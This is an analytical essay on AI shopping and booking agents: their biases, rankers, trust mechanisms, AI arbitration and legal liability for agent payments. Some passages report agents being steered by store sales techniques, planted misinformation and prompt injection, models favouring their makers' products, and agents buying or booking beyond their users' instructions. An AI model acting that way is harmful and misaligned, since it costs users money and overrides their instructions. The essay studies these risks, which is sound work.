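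*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two newer but small models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. With praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the job in 51% of trials, up from 16% without it. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

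Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found a similar limit in tests of five models in August and September 2026. The models were sensitive to the design of a tool's input fields. Renaming one field in an email tool cut that tool's share of choices from the 50% expected by chance to between 1% and 10%. But when only one tool could do what a request needed, all five models chose it, even if it came second.

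These biases matter most when the options are nearly equal. If an assistant picks one of two similar hotels for a silly reason, the traveller loses little, but the other hotel may lose most of its bookings and its owner may never find out why.

### Which weaknesses have shrunk

List order now affects the best models' choices much less. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five small models mostly took whichever hotel came first, so anyone who controlled the order would control 88% to 100% of their bookings. More capable models chose mainly by price and quality, but differed widely in how they weighed the two. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393.

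*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. Rank had less effect on which listings the agents inspected than it has on people, and it affected the agents' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) likewise found that people prefer early positions much more strongly than most models do.

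Agents cope less well with a store that has its own interests. *CAVEAT* used nine simulated marketplaces and eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased ranking and fees that appear late. None of the techniques involved a false statement. Across five model families, agents bought the best product for the user 78.6% of the time without the techniques and 17.3% with them. The results in its general store show how quickly OpenAI's models improved:

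| Model | Reasoning effort | Best product bought despite the sales techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Low | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | High | 90.0% |

This progress disappeared in a larger store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Without the sales techniques, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best product 90% of the time. With them, it stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never found the best product. Making the model write down the user's request and giving it a tool to check its search before buying raised its success to 80%, but such checks more than doubled the time a purchase took in the smaller store.

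Small models benefited much less. Qwen3.5-27B, which people can run on their own hardware, never found the best product in the general store without aids. It reached 4.2% with the same aids and 22.9% after extra training. This is a problem for the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose. These advocates would ideally run on the user's own device, but a model small enough to do so may be easy for a store to steer, even if it is completely loyal to its user.

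Early information also still carries too much weight. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on questions with conflicting evidence. When the models searched for themselves, the order of two conflicting documents on the first page shifted the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The preference for first proposals may have a similar cause, and gathering all the offers before judging any may reduce both effects.

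### The case for a central ranker

These weaknesses support an argument against open discovery. An assistant can't inspect every hotel in a large open network, so someone has to make a shortlist. Hotels will try to game it, and a large company that keeps its methods secret can best guard against this, because it sees the most attacks and doesn't reveal how to get around its defenses. An open network therefore ends up with a central ranker, as the web did with Google.

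Assistants do need a shortlist. Bansal and colleagues measured consumers' gain as the value of satisfied orders minus the price paid. When they gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, this gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Given only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

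A traveller's assistant can consult shortlists from several companies, but whether this protects the traveller depends on how the assistant combines them. Suppose a manipulative hotel has a 20% chance of getting onto each of three independent shortlists. If the assistant merges the lists, the hotel will be on the merged list 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% for a single list. If the assistant considers only hotels that appear on at least two lists, the figure falls to about 10%. However, that rule also hurts honest newcomers. A new guesthouse with a 30% chance of making each list would be considered only 22% of the time, down from 30% with a single list. And if the same trick works on all three rankers, consulting more of them doesn't help.

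Assistants can also check some claims themselves, for example by asking the hotel's agent for the full price and confirming that the room is available. Directories can make this easier without being large or secretive. When Wang put tools' limits in structured fields and removed the sales text, nano chose correctly on numeric limits 88% of the time, up from 49%. Directories could also randomize the order of equally suitable listings. *BiasBusters* (2025) notes that this can correct a bias toward certain positions but not one toward particular tools. Random order also doesn't solve the shortlist problem, since a random ten of 2,000 hotels probably won't include the best one.

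Looking up a claim can also mislead an agent. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) found that false information planted online could mislead some frontier models when they looked up an unfamiliar claim in a listing. Stronger models searched more often, which sometimes increased their exposure. A ranker may not gain much protection by trusting lower results less. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents reached false conclusions about 65% of the time whether misleading material appeared at the front or the back of the search results.

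Only past guests can report whether a room is clean, so rankers that handle more bookings have a real advantage. Suppose a hotel has 200 bookings a year and cheats one guest in ten. A ranker that handles 5% of those bookings would see about ten stays and one complaint, which could be bad luck. A ranker that handles all of them would see 20 complaints. Small rankers could match this by pooling feedback from verified bookings, but the largest ranker would have little reason to contribute. The pool would also need to guard against fake reviews and keep guests' travel private.

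Keeping the ranking formula secret is less essential than the argument assumes. Ramji and colleagues designed a payment-based score that limits what attackers can gain even if they know the formula. Secret formulas can also be manipulated. In February 2011, The New York Times reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had ranked first on Google for months in searches such as "dresses" and "bedding", helped by paid links on thousands of unrelated websites. Google pushed the retailer's pages far down its results only after the newspaper had noticed the problem.

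The argument therefore makes a good case for a few rankers with plenty of data, but it doesn't show that there has to be only one.

### When the ranker is the manipulator

A central ranker can protect travellers from dishonest hotels and still sell the top positions. In *CAVEAT*'s general store, GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort bought the best product every time when the store used no sales techniques. Sponsored placement alone reduced that rate to 63.3%, and biased ranking alone reduced it to 75%.

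Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that a store has more influence over agents than its sellers do. Rewriting a description gained a seller a few percentage points on average, whereas the store's "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chances of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%. The "Sponsored" label did little to protect buyers. With Claude Sonnet 4, an 8% price cut offset that label, while moving a product from the bottom row to the top had the same effect as halving its price.

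Large companies that control rankings have used this power to favor themselves. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results and demoting rival services. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission also took the preliminary view that Amazon's method of choosing a product's featured offer favored its own retail business and sellers that used its delivery services. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first.

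An assistant maker can also favor its own products, even if it uses an honest directory. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked frontier models to recommend coding agents and found that they tended to favor their own makers' products. Claude models tended to recommend Claude Code, for example, and OpenAI's models Codex. There were exceptions, and the models may just have the most information about these products, but the effect on competitors is the same.

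Paid recommendations may be harder to resist in conversation than in a list. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, in which far more people chose sponsored e-books when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared through ordinary search placement. The researchers didn't find that people valued the books they chose significantly less, so the harm to buyers is less clear than the benefit to advertisers.

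The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favoring their own products in rankings, but regulators have to detect the favoritism first. Detection is easier when there are competing rankers. If two directories usually put a hotel near the top and a third, which owns a rival hotel, puts it on page four, an assistant that searches all three can notice the difference by comparing them.

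## What it costs to trust a stranger without an intermediary

A hotel that earned its place on every shortlist can still take a traveller's money and give the room to someone else. Trust here means being willing to bear a loss if the other side cheats. A traveller who pays $200 in advance trusts the hotel with $200. If the traveller pays on leaving, the hotel takes the risk.

Platforms make the risk of dealing with a stranger tolerable by screening sellers, recording how they behave, holding the buyer's money until the seller delivers (*escrow*), settling disputes, and compensating buyers when something goes wrong. A protocol can fully replace only the escrow. It can transmit credentials and reviews, but someone still has to check the sellers and write honest reviews. It can carry out a ruling, but someone often has to decide the dispute first. It can compensate a buyer only with money that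 somebody has already deposited.

### When reputation is enough

Suppose a seller earns a margin of *m* on each sale and values each future sale at a fraction *d* of the one before it. The fraction is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the next customer may never come. If cheating once ends the business, the seller gives up *m* × *d* on the next sale, *m* × *d*² on the one after that, and so on. These losses add up to *m* × *d*/(1 − *d*), so the seller stays honest when

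*m* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ the one-time gain from cheating.

With a margin of $2 and a *d* of 0.95, the limit is $38, so a seller stays honest if cheating would gain them $30 but not if it would gain them $50. With the same margin, a guesthouse that opens only for the festival might have a *d* of 0.5 and a limit of $2.

A seller who takes the payment and delivers nothing saves the cost of delivery, which is the price minus the margin. The $38 limit therefore corresponds to a $40 sale with a 5% margin. More generally, reputation prevents this theft only if the margin is at least a fraction 1 − *d* of the price. If assistant agents push prices down by comparing every seller, they also reduce what a seller loses by cheating.

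The calculation assumes that later buyers hear about the fraud and can recognize the seller. If the cheat can instead restart under a new name, and earns nothing on the next five sales while buyers are still wary, it loses $2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵). The limit then falls from $38 to about $8.60 plus the cost of the new name. Preventing outright theft would require a margin of about 19% of the price instead of 5%.

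New names are cheap on open registries. Xiong and colleagues found single Ethereum transactions that registered as many as 182 agents. The ERC-8004 standard also makes each identity a transferable token, so a cheat might skip the five lean sales by buying an established name from a seller leaving the market. The limit would then depend on the price of an established name.

Reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because customers entrust more money to a seller with a good record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that earns a fee on the money passing through it and can steal a share of that money. When reputation changes slowly and the seller has posted no bond, temptation grows with reputation if the share it can steal, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds the fee. In the paper's main example, the fee is 6% and the seller can steal 70%. At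 a *d* of 0.95, the product is 3.5%, which is below the fee, so a better reputation makes the seller more reliable. At 0.9 it is 7%, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. Good reviews are therefore weaker evidence of a seller's reliability than they seem, though a well-regarded seller with a *d* of 0.9 won't necessarily cheat.

Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheat to start again generally deters cheating better than lowering its score, because a cheat that keeps its name also keeps part of its track record. It is therefore a mistake for a directory to punish fraud only by subtracting a star.

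### Why honest newcomers pay

The five lean sales deter cheats only because everyone with a new name has to make them. An honest newcomer gives up about $9 in margins, slightly more than $8.60 because the first lean sale comes immediately. Extending the period to ten sales would raise the limit on cheating to about $15 and the honest newcomer's loss to about $16.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that better rules can't remove this burden. In its model, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Anyone can change names for free.

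If names were permanent, players could punish cheats individually and nearly everyone would cooperate. When players can take new names for free, cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players exploit them at first. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them, because in a large population somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are rare and the population is large, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues.

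The loss depends on turnover. If a fraction *a* of players leaves each round, the group loses *a*/(2 − *a*) of the possible gains to dues. This is about 5% when players stay for ten rounds on average and 14% when they stay for four. A market full of short-lived agents would therefore lose a relatively large share.

Dues imposed on newcomers are less wasteful when somebody receives them. A discount at a new guesthouse benefits its first guests, whereas restricting the guesthouse to tiny bookings loses it business and benefits nobody. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) nevertheless favors a version of the restriction, with caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight for agents with little reputation. Caps limit the damage from incompetent newcomers as well as dishonest ones, an advantage the model leaves out. But as the paper points out, an agent can also build up a reputation by accepting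 only easy work, so a long record of small successes is weak evidence that it can handle a large job.

An entry fee would let buyers trust newcomers immediately, but like a directory's deposit, it can keep out honest sellers with little money. Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a form of proof of personhood that allows each person one name per market. The issuer certifies the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature is copied onto the letter. Sellers who decline to use such a name reveal that they want to be able to disappear. Buyers can then trust newcomers who use one immediately, but everyone has to trust the issuer not to give anybody a second name.

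### Five substitutes for a platform's guarantee

Buyers who can't rely on reputation can ask for other kinds of protection. Each ties up somebody's money and works badly in some cases. The table shows how each applies to a $200 room.

| Substitute | Capital tied up | Who judges a dispute | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The buyer's $200 until the stay | An evaluator both sides accept | A caterer who needs the money to buy the food |
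| Posted bond | The seller's $200 for each unfinished booking | Whoever can confiscate the bond | Hundreds of frauds against one bond |
| Certification | None per booking, but the seller pays for inspections | The certifier, mostly before the sale | Standards that slip after the inspection |
| Insurance | The insurer's reserves, which premiums pay for | The insurer's claims staff | Invented claims and careless sellers |
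| Automatic settlement | The buyer's $200, locked in a program | Nobody: the program tests a condition fixed in advance | Anything the program can't observe |

Escrow costs little in interest. At 5% a year, locking up $200 for a month costs 82 cents. Deciding when to release the money is harder. If a hotel guest has to approve payment, a dishonest one can use the room and then demand a discount. If payment is automatic at check-in, the hotel has little reason to fix a broken shower. ERC-8183, a proposed escrow standard for agents, leaves the decision to an evaluator, who either pays the seller or refunds the buyer, but the standard doesn't provide the evaluator.

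A bond costs about the same in interest if it covers every booking in full, but an assistant may not know how many other buyers are relying on it. A $4,000 bond covers 20 bookings of $200, and a fraudulent hotel could sell 200 bookings in an afternoon. Gatta and colleagues find that as the required bond grows, honest sellers put no more effort into quality, and sometimes less. The seller must lock up more money for each extra customer, which makes a better reputation less profitable. They recommend the smallest bond that still prevents cheating, and collateral that has few other uses or earns interest while locked.

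Certification suits facts that change slowly, such as whether a hotel exists and has a fire exit. Its main weakness is that the seller usually pays the certifier. In 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. Agents have little certification so far. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, it had no confirmed deployment on the main networks they studied.

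Insurance is the only substitute that can readily pay more than the price of the room, for instance by covering the train ticket and festival pass that a cancelled room makes useless. But a hotel whose guests are insured has less reason to prevent losses, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers limit this problem in ordinary businesses by inspecting them, raising premiums after claims and refusing bad risks. An insurer that did this for agents would be screening sellers much as a platform does. It would also need records of past losses to set a price, and an agent with a month-old name doesn't have them.

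### Where automatic settlement works

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need automatic settlement because nobody can sue them. But someone may be able to sue an agent's owner. The paper proposes that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money, serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. For example, when one agent hires another to run a computation, the buyer's agent deposits the payment, the seller's agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract verifies the proof and pays.

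This arrangement works very well for work that a program can check, though checking sometimes takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence. A cryptographic proof that a neural network ran correctly takes orders of magnitude more time and memory than running it. Secure hardware adds little delay, but the buyer has to trust its design and maker. Signed logs add almost no overhead, but they provide only a record to audit, not proof that the result is correct. None of these methods can establish whether the buyer will like the result.

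Automatic settlement is less reliable when it depends on events outside the computer. For example, a contract might use an *oracle*, a system that brings outside data into a blockchain, to refund a traveller whose train is cancelled. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can show that a report came from a particular website but not that the report is true. The railway that owes the refund could also run that website. The money also has to stay within the contract's control, as *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) notes. Once the recipient has withdrawn it, the contract can't get it back.

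There is still demand for human judges in this field. In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a panel that covers disputes over smart contracts, which were meant to need no court.

### Work that no program can check

It is harder to check whether an agent has followed the instruction "find me a quiet room" than "find me a room under $200". The parties could define "quiet" as below 40 decibels between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., but then someone has to install a meter that both sides trust. The room could also meet that limit and still be above a kitchen that smells of fish. Translations, research reports and menus have the same problem, and they are the kind of work people would most like to hire agents to do.

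The prediction market Polymarket shows what happens when an automated system has to interpret ordinary language. People trade on questions about the world, and a system called UMA settles them:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond.
2. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands.
3. If somebody objects and posts a bond too, the question goes to a vote.
4. Holders of UMA's token vote, with more weight for those who have staked more.

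In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the photographs, but some traders called the outfit a suit and others objected that it had no tie and didn't match. UMA token holders voted "No". Losing traders complained that a small group of holders controlled the outcome, but UMA's co-founder denied this.

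Disputes are rare. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that 558 of 140,582 questions were disputed, or 0.4%. Assuming honesty and calling a judge only after a complaint can therefore settle most transactions cheaply. But the disputed questions accounted for about $972 million of trading, so people tend to need the judge when a lot of money is at stake.

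Writing clearer rules may not prevent many disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four AI models the rules for equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions and asked them to predict which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from changing facts and conflicting reports, which nobody can foresee from the rules.

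### Is it cheaper than a commission?

The table below combines the costs of the substitutes for an intermediary in two purchases, a $20 translation and a $2,000 group booking. All the inputs are illustrative except the $2,500 arbitration fee. Escrow and a bond of the same amount each tie up money for a month at 5% annual interest, certification costs the seller $1 per sale, insurance costs 1% of the price, and 2% of purchases lead to a dispute.

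| Cost per purchase | $20 translation | $2,000 booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on escrow and bond | $0.16 | $16.44 |
| Certification | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Insurance | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Disputes, if a person settles each for $100 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Total** | **$3.36** | **$39.44** |
| Total if each dispute costs $2,500 | $51.36 | $87.44 |
| Total if an AI settles each dispute for $1 | $1.38 | $37.46 |
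| Platform commission of 15% | $3.00 | $300.00 |

For the large booking, doing without a platform is much cheaper under all three assumptions about disputes. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because a platform's commission also pays for finding customers and processing payments. For the translation, the result depends almost entirely on the cost of judging. The open arrangement costs slightly more than the platform with a human judge and less than half as much as the platform with an AI judge.

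Average costs also don't show who has to pay first. A buyer won't spend $100 to recover $20, and a seller who knows this can cheat on small orders with little risk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a buyer pays a fixed amount to challenge a misdescribed product and, if the challenge succeeds, receives the money the seller had put in escrow. Buyers there have a reason to complain only if the escrowed sum is larger than the cost of the challenge. A platform can solve the problem more easily by refunding the $20 without investigating, because it sees each customer's history and can stop refunding those who complain about everything. An independent insurer could do the same if sellers shared enough of their records with it.

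### Can AI make judging cheap?

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) set the $2,500 fee for each claim or counterclaim. An AI summarizes the evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The written submissions alone can take six weeks, or longer if either side gets an extension. The arbitrator can order the loser to pay the fee in the final decision, but the person with the complaint has to advance it, and it is more than the price of the $2,000 booking.

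The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page reports cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives a projection of 30 to 45 days for a typical small case, compared with 60 to 75 without the AI. These figures began as estimates or trial results rather than a record of real cases, since the system had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Even if the savings are real, a 45% reduction doesn't help someone with a $20 complaint. For that, costs have to fall by more than 99%, which probably means removing the human from most cases.

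Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work. They asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using web searches. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the token holders' decision 89.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 88% of the time. Both models are more than a year old. However, the token holders may have been wrong, and the study relied on instructions to keep the models from reading anything published after the vote, so some of the agreement may reflect later news reports. The result also may not carry over to a dispute about whether a hotel room was quiet, because only the guest and the hotel know that, while most Polymarket questions concern public events.

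An AI judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if people have to risk some money before they complain. Suppose it errs at random in one case in ten. A guest who invents a complaint about a $200 room then has a 10% chance of a refund, so a deposit of about $22, forfeited if the guest loses, cancels the expected profit (0.1 × $200 ≈ 0.9 × $22). If the judge errs in four cases in ten, as it might when the only evidence is two conflicting stories, the deposit has to be about $133. Many honest guests would refuse to risk that much. Better models can reduce errors in reading the evidence, but they can't replace missing evidence. AI also makes it easier to fake a photograph of a dirty bathroom, and a seller may try to manipulate the judge with the same prompt injections that work on some shopping agents.

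AI judging is therefore most likely to cost less than a platform's commission on small digital tasks, where the AI can examine the work itself. It can check a translation against the original for a few cents, whereas a simple program couldn't judge the translation's quality. For a large booking, judging is not the main expense, and both sides may reasonably want a person to decide. Courts may also require a human decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award because it relied too much on AI.

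Someone also has to run the AI judge. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes one to decide what evidence a market should accept. The paper would fund the judge through transaction fees and concedes that it remains "a centralized point of failure". Competition would give each judge less power, but a hotel would choose a lenient judge and a guest a strict one. They would have to agree on one before the booking, when neither expects a dispute, and most would probably accept whichever one their software suggested.

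## Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong

A judge can decide whether a hotel kept its promise, but that doesn't settle who pays if the hotel kept it and the traveller's AI assistant booked the wrong weekend. US law doesn't hold an AI agent itself responsible (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a person or a company has to bear the loss.

### Four ways to lose $500

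A traveller could lose $500 on a hotel booking in four ways:

- *Stolen credential.* A thief gets the traveller's card number or bank login and books a room.
- *Exceeded instructions.* The traveller told the assistant to find a room without booking it, and the assistant booked one.
- *Misunderstood instructions.* The traveller asked for "the festival weekend", and the assistant chose the wrong one of two.
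- *Dishonest seller.* The assistant followed its instructions, but the room doesn't exist.

Payment companies have decades of experience with thieves and dishonest sellers, but much less with the other two failures, which can occur even when everyone is honest. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

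Deciding who pays is even harder when an agent misunderstands its user. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within its $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. In this example, the user authorized every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

### How cards handle a dispute

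A *payment rail* is a system for moving money between parties, including its rules on refunds, disputes and fraud losses. On the card rail, the *issuer* is the bank that gave the traveller the card, and the *acquirer* is the bank or payment company that collects card payments for the hotel. The *network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two and sets the rules they follow.

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment. If the room doesn't exist, it works roughly like this:

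1. The traveller complains to the issuer, which usually refunds the $500 provisionally.
2. The issuer sends a chargeback through the network, with a code for the reason, such as fraud or a service the seller never provided.
3. The acquirer takes the $500 back from the hotel.
4. The hotel accepts this or sends evidence that it kept its side of the deal.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

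If the hotel has vanished, the acquirer loses the money. As an illustration, suppose a hotel takes $100,000 a month in bookings, all paid three months ahead. Its acquirer could have to refund $300,000 at any time. If the acquirer keeps 0.3% of each payment, it earns $300 a month, so the loss from one bankruptcy would equal about 83 years of income from that hotel. Acquirers therefore investigate sellers, turn some away, and hold back some of the money from sales. Mastercard keeps a list of sellers that acquirers have dropped. A seller stays on it for five years and may struggle to find another acquirer.

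The network usually bears none of these losses, but it has a great deal of influence because its rules determine who bears them. Wagman recalls that the networks promoted chip cards by making whichever party hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud.

A network could do the same with agents. Suppose fraud costs 1% of the value of agents' purchases, and sellers bear that cost only when the agent isn't registered with the network. A seller with a 5% profit margin would lose a fifth of its profit on sales to unregistered agents. Many sellers would refuse those agents, even though the network hadn't banned them.

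### One booking on three rails

The table shows who would probably bear the $500 loss under US consumer rules. A *stablecoin* is a digital token designed to match the value of an ordinary currency, here the dollar.

| Failure | Credit card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Hotel or issuer | Bank, though a traveller who reports late may bear some or all of it | Traveller |
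| Exceeded instructions | Unsettled, often the traveller | Probably the traveller | Traveller |
| Misunderstood instructions | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Dishonest seller | Hotel, or its acquirer if the hotel has vanished | Traveller | Traveller |

Cards offer much better protection against thieves and dishonest sellers, but hardly any against a misunderstanding. If the assistant books a nonrefundable room for the wrong weekend, the hotel can answer a chargeback by showing that it held the room. The traveller could ask the assistant's maker for compensation, but few people would sue over $500.

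Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law on electronic payments, limits what customers lose when someone takes money from their account by bank transfer or debit card without permission. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limit at $50 for customers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 for those who take longer. If customers don't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, they may have to bear any later losses that a report would have prevented.

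These limits protect customers only if the transfer was "unauthorized". The eCFR definition excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016) adds that the customer is "fully liable" if such a person, for instance a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority given.

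An AI agent isn't a person, so a court might treat the company behind it as the person who received the login, or might treat the agent as the customer's own tool, in which case the customer made the transfer. The traveller probably bears the loss either way. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) likewise warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

By contrast, *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same regulation. Banks have some reason to worry even if the customer usually loses, because they have to investigate claims and the law makes them prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. The Consumer Bankers Association expects people to turn to their banks when an agent's purchase goes wrong.

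Prompt injection makes it harder to tell whether a payment was authorized. Under the CFPB's comment, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the card or login through fraud. That covers a malicious web page that steals the traveller's card number. It may not cover a page that tricks the assistant into paying a fake hotel, because the swindler never gets the card number.

A different law covers credit cards and caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50. However, a cardholder who lets someone else use the card may have to pay for whatever that person appeared entitled to buy. The law also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, which helps with a fake hotel but not with a real room the agent booked for the wrong date. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks go further than either law requires by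 removing cardholders' liability for unauthorized payments and adding chargeback rights, which they fund through fees on merchants.

Stablecoin payments have no equivalent. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility among the defining features of cryptocurrencies. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed extending Regulation E to some stablecoin payments, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

### Europe and Britain

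European Union law puts more of the burden on payment companies. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the agreed way. If the payer denies this, their bank has to prove it. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest.

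The same directive makes it difficult for an agent to buy anything while its user is away. For most online payments, the payer has to confirm their identity in two ways, and the confirmation has to be tied to the exact amount and recipient. Some payments of up to €30 are exempt, as are payments to businesses on the payer's list of trusted recipients. An agent could therefore reorder detergent from a familiar shop without asking, but it would usually need its user's approval to book a $500 room at an unfamiliar hotel.

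Consumer law helps with some misunderstandings. People in the EU and Britain can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so an assistant that orders the wrong toaster does little damage. But this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates. New EU product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but don't compensate people for purely financial losses such as a wasted booking.

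Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into transferring money to a swindler, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. A traveller who transfers $500 to a fake hotel would probably get most or all of it back, whereas an American would probably lose it. It is less clear what happens if the swindler deceives the traveller's agent and the traveller never sees the fake listing. The rule excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it wouldn't cover a booking for the wrong weekend.

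### What lawmakers and regulators did in 2026

In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association found that US federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments made by agents, and it didn't expect new rules soon. In June, Congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for agent payments that go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Wagman wrote in November that there was no rule yet on whether the user, the agent's provider, the seller, the platform or the payment company should bear the loss.

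Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. Fortune reports that the bill would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time, and would direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. But it wouldn't expressly require the provider, shop and payment service to link their records, so it might not settle the dispute over the shirt.

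A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This is one official's opinion, but it fits Wagman's suggestion that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, since the traveller can't fix the model and the hotel can't see what the traveller asked for.

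Responsibility is clearer when a seller's own agent makes the mistake. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Google's signed mandates

Several new payment schemes try to prove what a user agreed to. The most detailed is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed statements called *mandates*. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. If the traveller wants the assistant to book a room later without asking again, the process works roughly like this:

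1. The assistant drafts two *open mandates*, which set conditions for the purchase and the payment, such as the dates and a limit of $500.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the traveller for approval. The signed mandates name the assistant's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The traveller leaves. The assistant chooses a hotel, and the hotel signs a record of the booking and its price.
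4. The assistant signs two *closed mandates* for this booking. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the hotel's record, so nobody can attach the mandate to a different booking.
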